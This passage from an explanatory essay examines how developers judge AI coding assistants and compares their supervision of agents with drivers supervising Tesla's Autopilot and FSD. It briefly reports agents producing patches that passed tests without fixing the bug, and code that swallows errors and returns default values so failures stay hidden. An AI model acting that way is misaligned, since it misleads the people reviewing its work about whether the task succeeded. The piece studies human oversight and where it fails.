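Surveys produce much larger numbers. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work was with AI, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

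Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, while AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours of work. Doing everything without AI would have taken 156 hours, so the researcher could report being 3.9 times as fast. But without AI they would never have built the website, and it may add very little value to their work.

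METR warns that the answers may not reflect reality. It notes that developers in its first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. It also looked closely at the seven people who gave at least two estimates of tenfold value or more. Two of them had published work METR could examine, and it was confident that both had overstated the change. Two of the questions about value should have produced equivalent answers but didn't, which suggests that people find such questions hard to answer.

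The sample may also be skewed. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have unusually strong views about AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial, they may have overcorrected, or their work may benefit less from AI. METR weakly favors the first explanation. It still doesn't consider the median answers implausible.

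Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and also found that perceived effects were more often positive than objective or statistically tested ones. Survey wording may contribute to this gap, because someone who disagrees that AI has improved their productivity may mean either that it made no difference or that it slowed them down.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), another review, compares METR's 19% slowdown with a 50% gain that Anthropic's staff self-reported in 2025, and attributes the difference only to how they were measured. That goes too far, since the two groups also had different codebases and tasks and may have had different amounts of practice with the tools. METR's first trial is better evidence because it compares measured and perceived effects for the same people.

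Developers can also underestimate the benefit. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out that participants in the Copilot trial estimated a productivity gain of about 35%, although finishing in 56% less time means working at more than twice the speed. Their task was short and self-contained, and AI helped far more with it than in the mature projects in METR's trial. In both trials, developers' estimates were closer to a moderate gain than the measured effects were.

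Ordinary experience may do little to correct such estimates, because programming tasks vary so much in how long they take. Lijo calculated that a trial with METR's 246 tasks could reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 tasks. A developer who does five tasks a week would need more than five years to reach that number, even if they randomly decided whether to use AI for each task and recorded how long it took.

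## How developers learn when to trust the tools

Developers need to know how often an assistant will get a given kind of task right. This is more basic than knowing how much time it saves, which experience may teach them little about. They start with an expectation, often from colleagues or the internet, and adjust it as they use the tool. How accurate their expectation becomes depends largely on which tasks they try and whether they notice the failures.

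### Calibrated trust

The terms used to discuss trust in coding assistants come from research on older machines, such as autopilots and paper mill controllers. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's abilities is overtrust, and it can lead to overreliance, which Lee and See call misuse. A developer might merge an agent's change to a payment system without reading it because the last ten small fixes were fine. Trust that falls short of the machine's abilities is distrust, and it can lead to underuse, or disuse. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Similarly, a developer might rename a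 function by hand in 30 files after one bad experience with an agent.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behavior, so the two can differ. A developer may trust an assistant to fix a typo but still fix it by hand because writing the request would take longer. Another may distrust the assistant but use it anyway because the work is due that night.

A developer's trust can also match an agent's average reliability but be wrong for each task. Lee and See use "resolution" for how closely trust follows differences in capability. A developer with poor resolution might expect the agent's average success rate on both a simple renaming and a race condition, and so check the renaming too carefully and the race condition not carefully enough. "Specificity" is the degree to which trust applies to one function of a machine instead of the whole. A developer with high specificity might trust an agent's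 unit tests but not its database queries.

In Lee and See's model, people form beliefs about a machine from information that includes its reputation and gossip about it. These beliefs shape their trust in the machine, which influences how much they rely on it, and using it gives them new information. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (Borg, 2024) adopts a similar model from Hoff and Bashir, which separates the trust people learn before they use a system from the trust that changes as they use it.

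This cycle probably corrects overtrust more easily than distrust. A developer who relies on an agent too much will see at least some of its failures, but one who has stopped using it can learn about it only from other people's reports.

### What a short record proves

If an agent completes its first five tasks correctly, its true success rate could still be as low as 55%, at a one-sided 95% confidence bound. With a success rate of p and independent tasks, the chance of five successes in a row is p⁵, which is about 5% when p is 0.55. After n successes in n attempts, the bound is 0.05^(1/n).

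| Record | Lowest true success rate consistent with it |
|---|---|
| 5 successes in 5 | 55% |
| 10 in 10 | 74% |
| 19 in 20 | 78% |
| 20 in 20 | 86% |
| 59 in 59 | 95% |

Early failures are equally weak evidence. An agent with a 95% success rate will fail its first task 5% of the time, so one failure in one attempt is consistent with a 95% rate. Two failures in two attempts are consistent with a 78% rate. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and every developer gives up at the first failure, about 49% of them will give up within three tasks (1 − 0.8³).

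Developers can learn more from a task than whether the agent succeeded. Reading the patch may show that the agent succeeded by luck, or that it failed only because a setting was missing. However, the bounds assume that past tasks are a random sample of future work, so twenty fixes in one module are weaker evidence about the rest of the project than the table suggests.

### When the mix of tasks changes

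Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. A developer whose work is 80% easy and 20% hard will see a success rate of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%. If the mix shifts to half easy and half hard, the rate falls to 67.5%. Failures roughly double, from 16 to about 32 in every 100 tasks, and the developer could easily conclude that the agent has got worse, even though only the mix of tasks has changed.

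A developer who expects an 84% success rate on every kind of task expects more than twice the true rate on hard ones. Keeping a separate record for each kind would correct this, but each record would be shorter. Twenty tasks from the first mix would include only four hard ones, and two successes in four are consistent with true rates from 10% to 90%, using the same one-sided bound in each direction.

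Developers may well delegate a larger share of hard tasks as they come to trust the tools. In the survey *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), respondents who used AI and agents more were also more willing to take risks for a larger payoff. If that willingness leads them to delegate harder tasks, they will be relying on a record built mostly from easier ones.

### First impressions of coding assistants

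Studies of how developers learn when to trust AI coding assistants are hard to compare because few of them define trust. For *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), Baltes, Speith and colleagues searched 2,670 papers published from 2022 to 2024 in leading software engineering conferences and journals. Of the 58 that mentioned trust in the title or abstract, three defined it and one used an established model of trust.

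Baltes and colleagues object most to studies that treat the share of suggestions developers accept as a measure of trust. Acceptance is a behavior, and a developer may accept a suggestion to meet a deadline, or accept it and then rewrite half of it. Even a perfect measure of how much developers trust a tool wouldn't show whether they trust it the right amount. This second objection also applies to most studies that ask developers about trust directly.

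*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71 advanced computer science students before and after a lecture on GitHub Copilot, and again after a ten-day project. About half had never used Copilot. The lecture explained how language models work, showed Copilot succeeding and failing, and included a short exercise. For the project, each student used Copilot to add a feature to IDLE, a Python code editor with about 23,500 lines of code.

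After the lecture, 49% of the students said their trust in Copilot had risen and 17% said it had fallen. After the project, 39% said it had risen further or for the first time, and 37% said it had fallen. All of them had built the same feature in the same codebase. Among those whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned Copilot's correct code, and among those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned its incorrect code. Differences in the students' skill and prompts, or chance, could explain why their responses diverged.

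Average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose only slightly, from 2.96 to 3.15 on a five-point scale. Students' sense that they knew what Copilot would do next time changed the most, rising from 2.59 to 3.58 after the lecture alone. Shah and colleagues didn't test whether students could actually predict when Copilot would succeed, so the study can't show whether their trust became better calibrated. The study also had no comparison group.

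Many developers have an opinion of a tool before they try it. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *It would work for me too*, interviewed 17 developers who read or wrote about AI coding tools in online communities. The interviewees used other people's accounts to work out what a tool could do, and used signals from the community to judge particular suggestions. Because they all already took part in such communities, the study can't show how much reputation matters to developers in general.

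Other people's reports can cover far more experience than one developer could gain alone, but they are a selective sample. If 10,000 people try a task on which a tool succeeds 1% of the time, about 100 will succeed, and a few impressive posts from them could make the tool look reliable. The posts may also leave out how large the project was or how many attempts it took.

Reputation also affects how people approach a particular piece of work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey in which 65% of code reviewers initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones, 24% trusted both equally, and 11% trusted the AI-written ones more. Neither programming nor reviewing experience predicted the size of this difference in trust. Some extra caution seems reasonable, since the Python projects described earlier merged agents' pull requests less often than people's.

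An interview study by Wang and colleagues found that developers' trust in a tool depends on its perceived ability, among other qualities, and varies with the complexity and stakes of the task, according to *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026).

Bappy and colleagues saw less of this adjustment in practice. They interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched them complete security-related tasks with Google's Gemini CLI. The developers trusted routine code and security-critical code to a similar degree, which Lee and See would call low specificity. None included security requirements in their first prompt, even those who had just described the relevant risks in the interview. The sample is small, and people may take less care in a test session than with their employer's code. Still, the difference between what these developers said and what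 they did is a reason not to rely on developers' accounts of their own caution.

People who use the tools more tend to trust them more. In the survey reported in *How developers split roles*, this trend was weak for individuals but clear in the averages. Of the respondents, 36% said they often trust the tools more than they trust themselves, and 47% disagreed. Heavier users were about as worried as lighter users about relying on AI too much. The survey can't show whether use builds trust or trust leads to more use, and higher trust isn't necessarily more accurate in either case.

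### How people check generated code

Developers can learn from a failure only if they detect it, so their checking habits limit what they can learn from experience. For *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) collected 527 written accounts from scientists and other researchers who write code, nearly all at US universities. Each account described one recent task and how the researcher decided whether the AI's output was acceptable. The table shows how often the 506 usable accounts mentioned each kind of check.

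| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting its output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a chart it produced | 16.2% |
| Automated tests | 2.8% |
| Review by another person | 2.0% |

Running code is a better way to find crashes than wrong answers. In 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, it was the only check people mentioned, and they often stopped once the original error message disappeared. Others were more careful. One researcher made two small data files with obvious right answers and ran the code on those first.

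People's confidence in their judgment had no clear relation to the checks they reported (its correlation with the number of different checks was 0.05). It correlated more strongly with their belief in the tool (0.33) and in their own ability to do the task (0.30). Years of experience made almost no difference to which checks people reported, but people with less than about four years tended to rate the tool above themselves, while those with more did the reverse.

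These are recollections, and people may have done checks they didn't mention. O'Brien and colleagues also didn't examine the code, so some of the confidence may have been deserved. An experiment by Perry and colleagues, which both Shah and Bappy cite, is more worrying. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe it was secure.

A table of earlier research in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) includes a study in which people with AI tools typed more per hour but ran their code less often. They may have trusted the tools too much, or they may have written longer pieces between runs, which would be harmless if they tested each piece properly.

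Some developers choose to check very little. *Good Vibrations?* (Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2025) studied "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and build quickly with little formal specification or testing. Drawing on 134 online posts, more than 5,000 comments and 11 interviews, it concluded that trust determines how far people move between delegating work to the AI and creating it together with the AI. Developers who delegate more as their trust grows probably also look at less of the code, so they see fewer reasons to trust the AI less.

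*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports a survey of professional users of AI assistants, conducted in October 2024 and again in April 2025, with 95 people answering both times. Most said they spent less time writing code, and their work shifted modestly toward checking it. Vella and Blincoe call directing, evaluating and correcting AI output "supervisory engineering work".

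### Whether failures count for more than successes

The experiments that track trust through individual successes and failures come from outside programming, mostly from research on robots. Their findings may apply only partly to coding assistants, because a wrong patch is often harder to notice than a robot dropping an object.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot on construction tasks. Their average trust started at 65.3, rose 11.2 points to 76.5 after the robot delivered materials successfully, and fell 19.5 points to 57.0 after it failed. An apology and a sad face brought trust back to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In a second task, trust fell 20.1 points after the robot failed, and the apology restored 38% of the loss.

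It can be reasonable for trust to fall more after a failure than it rises after a success, because a failure is more informative to someone who already expects success. Suppose a developer expects a success rate of m and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from n earlier tasks. Under the usual rule for updating such an estimate, one success raises it by (1 − m)/(n + 1) and one failure lowers it by m/(n + 1). With m = 0.8 and n = 10, a success adds 1.8 percentage points and a failure removes 7.3. The robot's failure always came after a success, so the experiment can't separate the effect of failing from the effect of disappointing someone.

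Early failures may matter more than later ones. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people rated a robot that helps with bathing lower when it first made errors, but their ratings returned almost to the original level even though the errors continued. People may have decided that the errors were minor, or they may have just become used to them, in which case their trust recovered without good reason.

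Trust usually recovers when a machine starts to succeed again. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), 326 people watched videos of a robot and said whether they would bet on it. After two further successes, all groups rated it as more reliable than they had at the start. Those who had seen it fail still rated it lower than the others did (3.88 versus 4.58), which is sensible given the worse record they had seen. *Making an agent's trust stable in a series of success and failure* (2023) also tested whether mistakes make trust harder to regain, and found no support for the idea.

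These results suggest that one bad experience needn't put people off a tool permanently, as long as they keep using it. The researchers showed participants the later successes, but a developer who has switched to another assistant won't see them.

The way people return to a tool after it fails can also mislead them. *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023) describes how people rebuild trust in a voice assistant through simple tasks, such as asking for a song, before they return to using all its features. This is cautious, but success on easy tasks is weak evidence of success on hard ones. An agent with the 95% and 40% success rates from the earlier example has a 77% chance of completing five easy tasks in a row and only a 1% chance of completing five hard ones.

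Explanations can also restore trust. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a study with 38 participants, trust after a robot's trust-breaking behavior recovered to 7.89 if the robot explained itself and 6.21 if it didn't. An explanation helps people calibrate their trust only if it contains accurate information about when the machine will fail again. Coding agents can write a fluent account of any mistake, so a developer may feel reassured even though another failure is just as likely.

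These results don't show whether failing an apparently easy task reduces trust in a coding assistant more than other failures do. Developers might naturally react that way, because a person who can't do something simple usually can't do something harder of the same kind. That inference is riskier with agents. In METR's test on its own repository, the models never completed the issue that the maintainers found easiest. A failure on an easy task is good evidence about how an agent will do on similar tasks, but weak evidence about how it will do on different ones.

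### Defects that appear late

All this assumes that the developer knows whether each task succeeded. If the agent's true success rate is p and the developer notices a share d of its failures, the success rate they see is p + (1 − p)(1 − d), because they count every unnoticed failure as a success. With a true rate of 70% and half the failures unnoticed, the agent appears to succeed 85% of the time.

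Failures that developers miss can make the worse of two tools look better. Suppose one tool succeeds on 90% of tasks and all its failures cause crashes, while another succeeds on 80% and a developer notices only a quarter of its failures. The first appears to succeed 90% of the time and the second 95%. More experience won't correct this error and will only make the developer more confident in the wrong estimate.

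Baltes and colleagues argue that software development makes such errors especially likely, though they support this with reasoning rather than their own data. Bugs and security holes often appear long after the developer accepted the code, and someone else, such as a reviewer, a security team or a user, often deals with them. The developer may have left the company by then. Even one who is still there would have to remember, months later, that an assistant wrote the faulty line and why it looked right.

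They also describe "trust laundering", in which developers who doubt an assistant accept its code because they trust the project's tests and reviews to catch any problems. This is reasonable only to the extent that the checks work, but METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. If reviewers also assume that the author has checked the code, each may be relying on a check that the other never did.

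### When a new model replaces the old one

A developer's experience with an assistant applies to a particular model, and vendors replace models often. Borg argues in a position paper that first experiences and an assistant's worst behavior can affect trust through several releases, even if the tool improves. Borg works at CodeScene, which is developing AI tools for improving existing code. The paper has no data of its own, so its argument is a plausible warning rather than a finding.

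Baltes and colleagues describe research on "trust transference", in which people's trust in a company extends to its products. In an experiment by Pareek and colleagues, cited by Bappy and colleagues, updating the model restored trust after AI failures better than the other strategies tested. These effects could lead developers to trust a new model before they have evidence of how it performs on their own work.

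A shift in the mix of tasks can also hide an improvement. Suppose a new model succeeds on 97% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, compared with 95% and 40% for the old model. A developer encouraged by the new model's reputation raises the share of hard tasks from 20% to 60%. The overall success rate falls from 84% to about 69%, so the new model looks clearly worse even though it is better at both kinds of task.

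Developers may not have time to learn each model's reliability from ordinary work. At five tasks a week, it would take about 12 weeks to collect the 59 straight successes needed to support a 95% success rate, and Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 after two and a half months. Developers could at least save some of the old model's tasks and give them to the new one, so that both are compared on the same work. If the old model failed eight of ten saved tasks and the new one fails two, a change in task difficulty can't explain the difference.

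## What partial automation of driving shows about human supervision

Even if a developer judges an agent well, some of its work will be wrong, and somebody has to notice. Drivers of partly automated cars have had a similar job for about a decade. The car does most of the driving, while the driver watches the road and steps in when it makes a mistake. Their record is useful evidence about supervision because cars log what the driver did in the seconds before a crash, and regulators publish what they find.

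### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

SAE International, which sets engineering standards, defines six levels of driving automation in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The level depends on who does the driving and who responds when the automation can't continue.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over in trouble |
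|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver does one, system does the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver, with or without a warning |
| 3 | System, in limited conditions | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, in limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives traffic jam assist as an example of Level 2. On a congested freeway, the car keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead and stays centered in its lane, while the driver watches and must be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching but must respond to the system's requests to take over. A Level 4 system must handle the situation itself even if nobody responds.

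Levels of driving automation describe the roles that designers expect people to fill, so a level indicates who is supposed to watch the road but is no evidence that anyone is doing so. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops monitoring the road while cruise control manages the speed. That person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

Systems below Level 5 also have an operational design domain, the roads and conditions they are designed to handle. A domain might be freeways in dry weather, or the streets of one city at any hour. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* adds that the levels describe features rather than vehicles, so one car can have a Level 2 feature for freeways and nothing above Level 1 for city streets.

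A developer who reviews everything an agent writes has a role close to that of a driver supervising Level 2 automation. But coding agents usually come without a statement of the conditions they are designed to handle, and an agent will start on a race condition in a huge codebase as readily as on a renaming. The developer has to learn those conditions from experience.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why this role is difficult, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is about operators in chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, which are hard to do well for someone who hasn't been running the process.

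Watching an automated system is difficult because so little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Industrial plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings at regular intervals to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

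Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but after months of watching may overshoot and have to correct, as an inexperienced operator does. Operators also usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

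An operator also needs to know what state the process is in. People who ran plants manually would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to intervene within seconds has no time for that.

The attention problem applies least to code. A patch doesn't change while a developer reviews it, so they can read it in the morning, take a break and run it again. The problem of knowing the current state applies much more. A developer who wrote a change knows which alternatives they rejected and why, but one who receives it after 40 agent steps has to reconstruct this from the patch. Skill loss seems plausible too, particularly for people who learned to program with an assistant, though Bainbridge's evidence comes from control rooms.

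She also pointed out the irony of installing a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asking the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't follow every step, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This is only partly true of programming, where checking is often easier than doing. Anyone can confirm that a list is in alphabetical order without knowing how to write a fast sorting program. But confirming that an agent put a fix in the right layer of Matplotlib is much harder.

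Checking a computer's work can also take more effort than the computer saves. Bainbridge describes an experiment by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. The maintainers whom AI slowed down in METR's first trial may have been in a similar position.

Her suggestions included letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift and designing automatic systems to fail obviously. An automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. An agent does something similar when it writes code that catches an error and returns a default value, so the program keeps running with wrong data.

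Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, with no new measurements, but it has lasted well. About 30 years later, a review called *The ironies of automation* concluded that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

### How drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to respond when they have to resume control. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual tests ranged from under one second to nearly 20. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. They were faster in urgent situations and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.

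These times are probably shorter than they would be in ordinary driving. Many participants were in simulators, knew they were in a study of automation, and received a warning. The times also run only to the driver's first response, which may not be the right one.

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested how drivers respond when the car doesn't ask them to take over. On a test track, drivers supervised a car that steered and braked very reliably for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road, and the automation didn't respond. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

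Those drivers had apparently seen the obstacle and expected the car to deal with it. A developer can make the same mistake by reading every line of a patch while assuming the agent had a reason for each one. Software that checks whether a developer has opened a file or scrolled to the end would not detect this mistake.

### When the machine improves and the watcher gets worse

If a system makes an error on a share e of tasks and a person catches a share c of those errors, the share of tasks with undetected errors is e(1 − c). Suppose an agent gets 10% of changes wrong and its developer catches 90% of the errors. Then 1% of all changes have undetected errors. If a better agent gets only 2% wrong, but its developer has become less careful and catches only half of the errors, the share is still 1%.

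| Out of 1,000 changes | Older agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 20 |
| Caught | 90 | 10 |
| Missed | 10 | 10 |
| Changes read for each error caught | 11 | 100 |

The catch rates of 90% and 50% are assumptions chosen to make the totals equal, not measurements from driving or programming. But the example shows how far attention would have to fall to cancel the improvement. If the developer still caught 70% of the errors, the better agent's uncaught error rate would be 0.6%, making it clearly safer. If the developer caught only 30%, the uncaught error rate would be 1.4%, making it worse. Even at 50%, the better agent leaves the developer with 10 repairs instead of 90.

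The last row is a reason to expect some decline. Someone who finds a mistake in every eleventh change regularly sees that reading is worthwhile, while someone who finds one in every hundred may go weeks without finding any. Bainbridge claimed that operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Victor and colleagues' result fits this claim, since their drivers had just used nearly faultless automation for half an hour. But they didn't test a less reliable system on the same track, so their experiment can't show how much of the drivers' failure was due to the system's reliability.

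Reviewers could also catch a smaller share of errors without becoming less attentive, because easy errors tend to disappear first. Early agents produced syntax errors that stopped the program at once, whereas some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the tests without fixing the bug properly. A reviewer who is just as careful as before will miss more errors of the second kind than of the first.

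### What investigators found about Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Tesla classifies Autopilot as Level 2. In August 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Teslas that had hit stopped emergency vehicles with Autopilot on.

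The cars checked drivers' attention mainly by detecting hands on the steering wheel. When NHTSA widened the investigation in 2022, it reported that most drivers in the crashes it had examined appeared to pass this check. Nine of eleven cars gave no attention warning until the last minute before the collision, and four of those gave none during the final stretch on Autopilot.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes before closing the case. According to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), it set aside 489 because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. In another 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions. In the other 111, the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer.

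For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been in view, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to respond, nearly twice the average response time in the takeover studies. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with usable records, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. In a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

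The accidental shutdowns are a different failure of supervision. A driver who pushed the wheel hard enough turned Autosteer off, but cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA studied in detail, the driver crashed within five seconds of turning Autosteer off. Many of these drivers probably thought the car was still steering.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier. Autopilot's checks on driver attention were weak, yet it would operate in a wide range of places. When the driver steered, Autopilot resisted and then switched off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The name may also have led drivers to think the car could drive itself. NHTSA judged that this produced a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. At least 13 fatal crashes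 involved foreseeable misuse of the system.

These findings can't show how often drivers catch hazards that Autopilot misses, because the investigators' files contain only crashes. Suppose drivers meet 10,000 such hazards, deal with 9,900 and crash into 100. The files would contain only the 100, and nearly all of those drivers would look inattentive. The data establish that many drivers failed to respond to hazards in plain view while satisfying Tesla's attention check, but not how often this happens or whether the same people would have crashed less without Autopilot.

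Tesla's published crash rates are based on incomplete data. NHTSA found that the company mostly receives data about crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys, and only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment. Senator Markey's office noted in a 2026 letter that a crash can also destroy the equipment that would have reported it, so some of the worst crashes may be missing.

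### The recall and its effect

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. A software update made the visual alerts more prominent, made Autosteer simpler to turn on and off, added checks on whether drivers were paying attention, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

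By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the cars (98.8%) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an unusually high completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't show whether drivers paid more attention afterwards.

NHTSA opened a new case to assess the remedy on the same day in April 2024 that it closed the original one. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same types and mentions concerns raised by crashes in updated cars and by NHTSA's own early tests. One part of the remedy let drivers switch on Autopilot with a single pull of a lever, to reduce confusion about which features were active. NHTSA found that this setting wasn't the default on cars already on the road. Owners had to turn it on in a menu, and they could change it back, even while driving.

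None of these documents estimates how many crashes the recall prevented. An estimate would require the miles driven on Autopilot before and after the update, equally complete crash reports from both periods, and a way to separate the recall's effect from the effects of Tesla's other software changes. So far, officials have only raised well-founded doubts about the remedy.

### Newer systems and current rules

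Tesla's more ambitious product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets and intersections. It is still Level 2, so the driver must watch at all times.

Some errors by Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) leave drivers little time to intervene. In October 2025, NHTSA began examining 58 reports of FSD breaking traffic laws, 14 of which involved crashes. In NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the most common complaints are that cars drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes. Some cars apparently stopped at a red light and then drove on before it changed. The investigation covers whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. Even an attentive driver can do little if a stationary car suddenly moves into an intersection.

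Another investigation concerns glare, fog and dust, which can blind FSD's cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which the system didn't recognize the problem or didn't warn the driver until just before impact. NHTSA had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, and Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three. When it upgraded the case in March 2026, NHTSA (2026) added six recent incidents that may be related. The case now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) told Tesla that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they had to intervene.

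On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove through the cones and flares around a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. Digital Trends reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Nobody had confirmed this from the car's data at the time of the report.

Courts have started to divide the responsibility. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 Autopilot crash, with damages of about $243 million, and a federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. In Europe, the Dutch regulator provisionally approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving in April 2026, and an EU-wide vote could happen in December at the earliest. Tesla has offered to call the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" there, after Germany's transport ministry objected to the name. China's mandatory standard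 for Level 3 and Level 4 systems takes effect in July 2027 and requires confirmatory tests by outside organizations.

### Removing the driver

Waymo, a sister company of Google, avoids the problem of inattentive drivers by running taxis with nobody at the wheel, at Level 4. To make this possible, it limits them to areas that it has chosen and mapped in detail. Tesla's Level 2 systems work in many more places but rely on the driver to correct their mistakes.

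People still help from a distance. If a car's software can't select a lane, for example, the car can stop and send a request to a remote worker. Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* reports that SAE's 2021 revision distinguishes such remote assistance from remote driving. The worker responds to requests as they come in instead of watching an uneventful road for hours, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit hardly matters.

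A driver can rely on the car to ask for help only if the car recognizes when it needs help. Coding agents are poor at this, as Trinh and colleagues found when they removed details from tasks. A developer who waited for an agent's questions instead of reading its work would miss most of the problems.

With nobody in the car to catch errors, c is close to zero, so the system's own error rate has to be low enough. Waymo has published the most detailed evidence that it is. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared crashes up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

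Waymo's own staff did this analysis. The human figures are also less certain than Waymo's, because people don't report every crash and researchers have to correct for the missing reports. Deaths are too rare to compare over this distance, since at roughly the US average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles. The results also apply only to the streets where Waymo operated. They are still much stronger evidence than Tesla's figures, because they match the type of road and include minor crashes as well as severe ones.

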